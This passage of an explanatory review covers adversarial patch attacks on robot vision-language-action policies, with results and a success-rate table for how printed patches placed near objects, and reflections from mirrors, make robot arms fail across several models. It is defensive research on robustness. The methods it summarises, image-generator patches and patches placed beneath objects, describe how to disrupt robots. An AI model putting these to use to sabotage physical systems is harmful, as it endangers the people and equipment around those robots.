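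Attacks have transferred less reliably to more distantly related models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 26% failure rate for UPA-RFAS on π0-FAST, compared with 21% for an ordinary picture.

#### Natural-looking patches

Han and colleagues made their own patches, which look like ordinary pictures, by using an image generator to alter a normal image until it pushed the policy towards a chosen action. Patches made with access to the model's parameters caused failure in every trial on both OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Patches made from simulated images, with access only to the model's outputs, caused failure in 86% of OpenVLA trials and all π0-FAST trials. A real Franka arm stopped when a printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

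A patch therefore doesn't have to look like a robot arm to a person. The researchers didn't test these patches for robot-like features, so the patches might still have them.

OpenVLA also failed more often with the unaltered starting picture, at an average rate of 39.5% compared with 23.5% with no patch. The no-patch rates are identical to those in the original 2024 study for every task set, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of tests.

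#### Patches placed near objects

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an attack can transfer between models without relying mainly on the arm. The researchers optimised a patch on FastWAM and placed it beneath an object that the robot had to handle. They tested it on FastWAM and four other policies, including LaWAM, which also predicts how scenes will change. The table gives average success rates (in %) over the four LIBERO task sets for one of their two versions. The last column gives the rate for the most damaging of three tabletop positions unrelated to the objects.

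| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under object | Optimised patch under object | Optimised patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 | 81.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 74.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 | 50.5 |

One patch greatly reduced the success of all five policies, and it worked best beside the object. If it worked mainly as a false arm, it is not obvious why being beside the object would matter.

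They then chose six tasks that involve two movable objects and put the same patch under the second object. Only 7 of 300 trials succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot handled the first object correctly. If the policy had mistaken the patch for its hand, it would probably have mishandled the first object too.

The wrist camera complicates this argument. The patch starts to fill the wrist image as the hand approaches the second object, so it may have most of its effect then. A policy that relies mainly on its wrist camera could handle the first object correctly even if the third-person image contained a convincing false arm. Repeating the test with policies that have only a third-person camera would settle this.

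Other patches interfere with how a policy locates the objects named in its instruction and make the robot's motion less smooth. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the original patches) describes such patches, made using only the first 40 frames of a run. Averaged over LIBERO's task sets, they succeeded against OpenVLA in about 81% of cases, compared with about 56% for action-error patches made from the same number of frames. This shows that interfering with how a policy locates objects can be an effective attack in its own right. It doesn't explain why one patch works on many tasks, because the attacker sees the start of the run that the patch is meant to disrupt.

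Based on these results, the arm is a good explanation for some transfer between tasks, especially in OpenVLA, but a poor general explanation for transfer between models.

### A mirror as an accidental attack

An ordinary mirror can also put a second arm in the image, and unlike a printed patch, the reflected arm moves whenever the real one does. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five robot-control systems on eight simulated tasks with one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. Averaged over these mirror setups, success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the system. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the robot by calling motion tools, had the smallest drop.

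On a real Franka, π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and to 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's fell from 60% to 30% and 10%, respectively.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated the simulated tests with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 120 matched pairs of runs, one with two mirrors and the other with two panels, the policy WALL-OSS failed only with the mirrors in 25 pairs and only with the panels in 2. For another policy, Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and 3. In at least half of the cases where a policy succeeded with the panels and with nothing added but failed with the mirrors, the robot touched neither surface. The reflections must therefore have caused many of the failures.

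It's much less clear that the reflected arm was responsible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe robots hitting the mirror, reaching for reflected objects and misjudging where real objects were. On the mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper on empty space and then raised it in 95.6% of trials, which it never did on the normal table. Confusing either the gripper or the object with its reflection could cause that mistake.

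Researchers could separate the two in simulation by having the mirror reflect the objects but not the robot, and then the robot but not the objects. If policies are mistaking the reflected hand for the real one, removing only the robot's reflection should restore much of the lost success. Wang, Xu and Li's score could also show whether the encoder represents the reflected hand as a robot.
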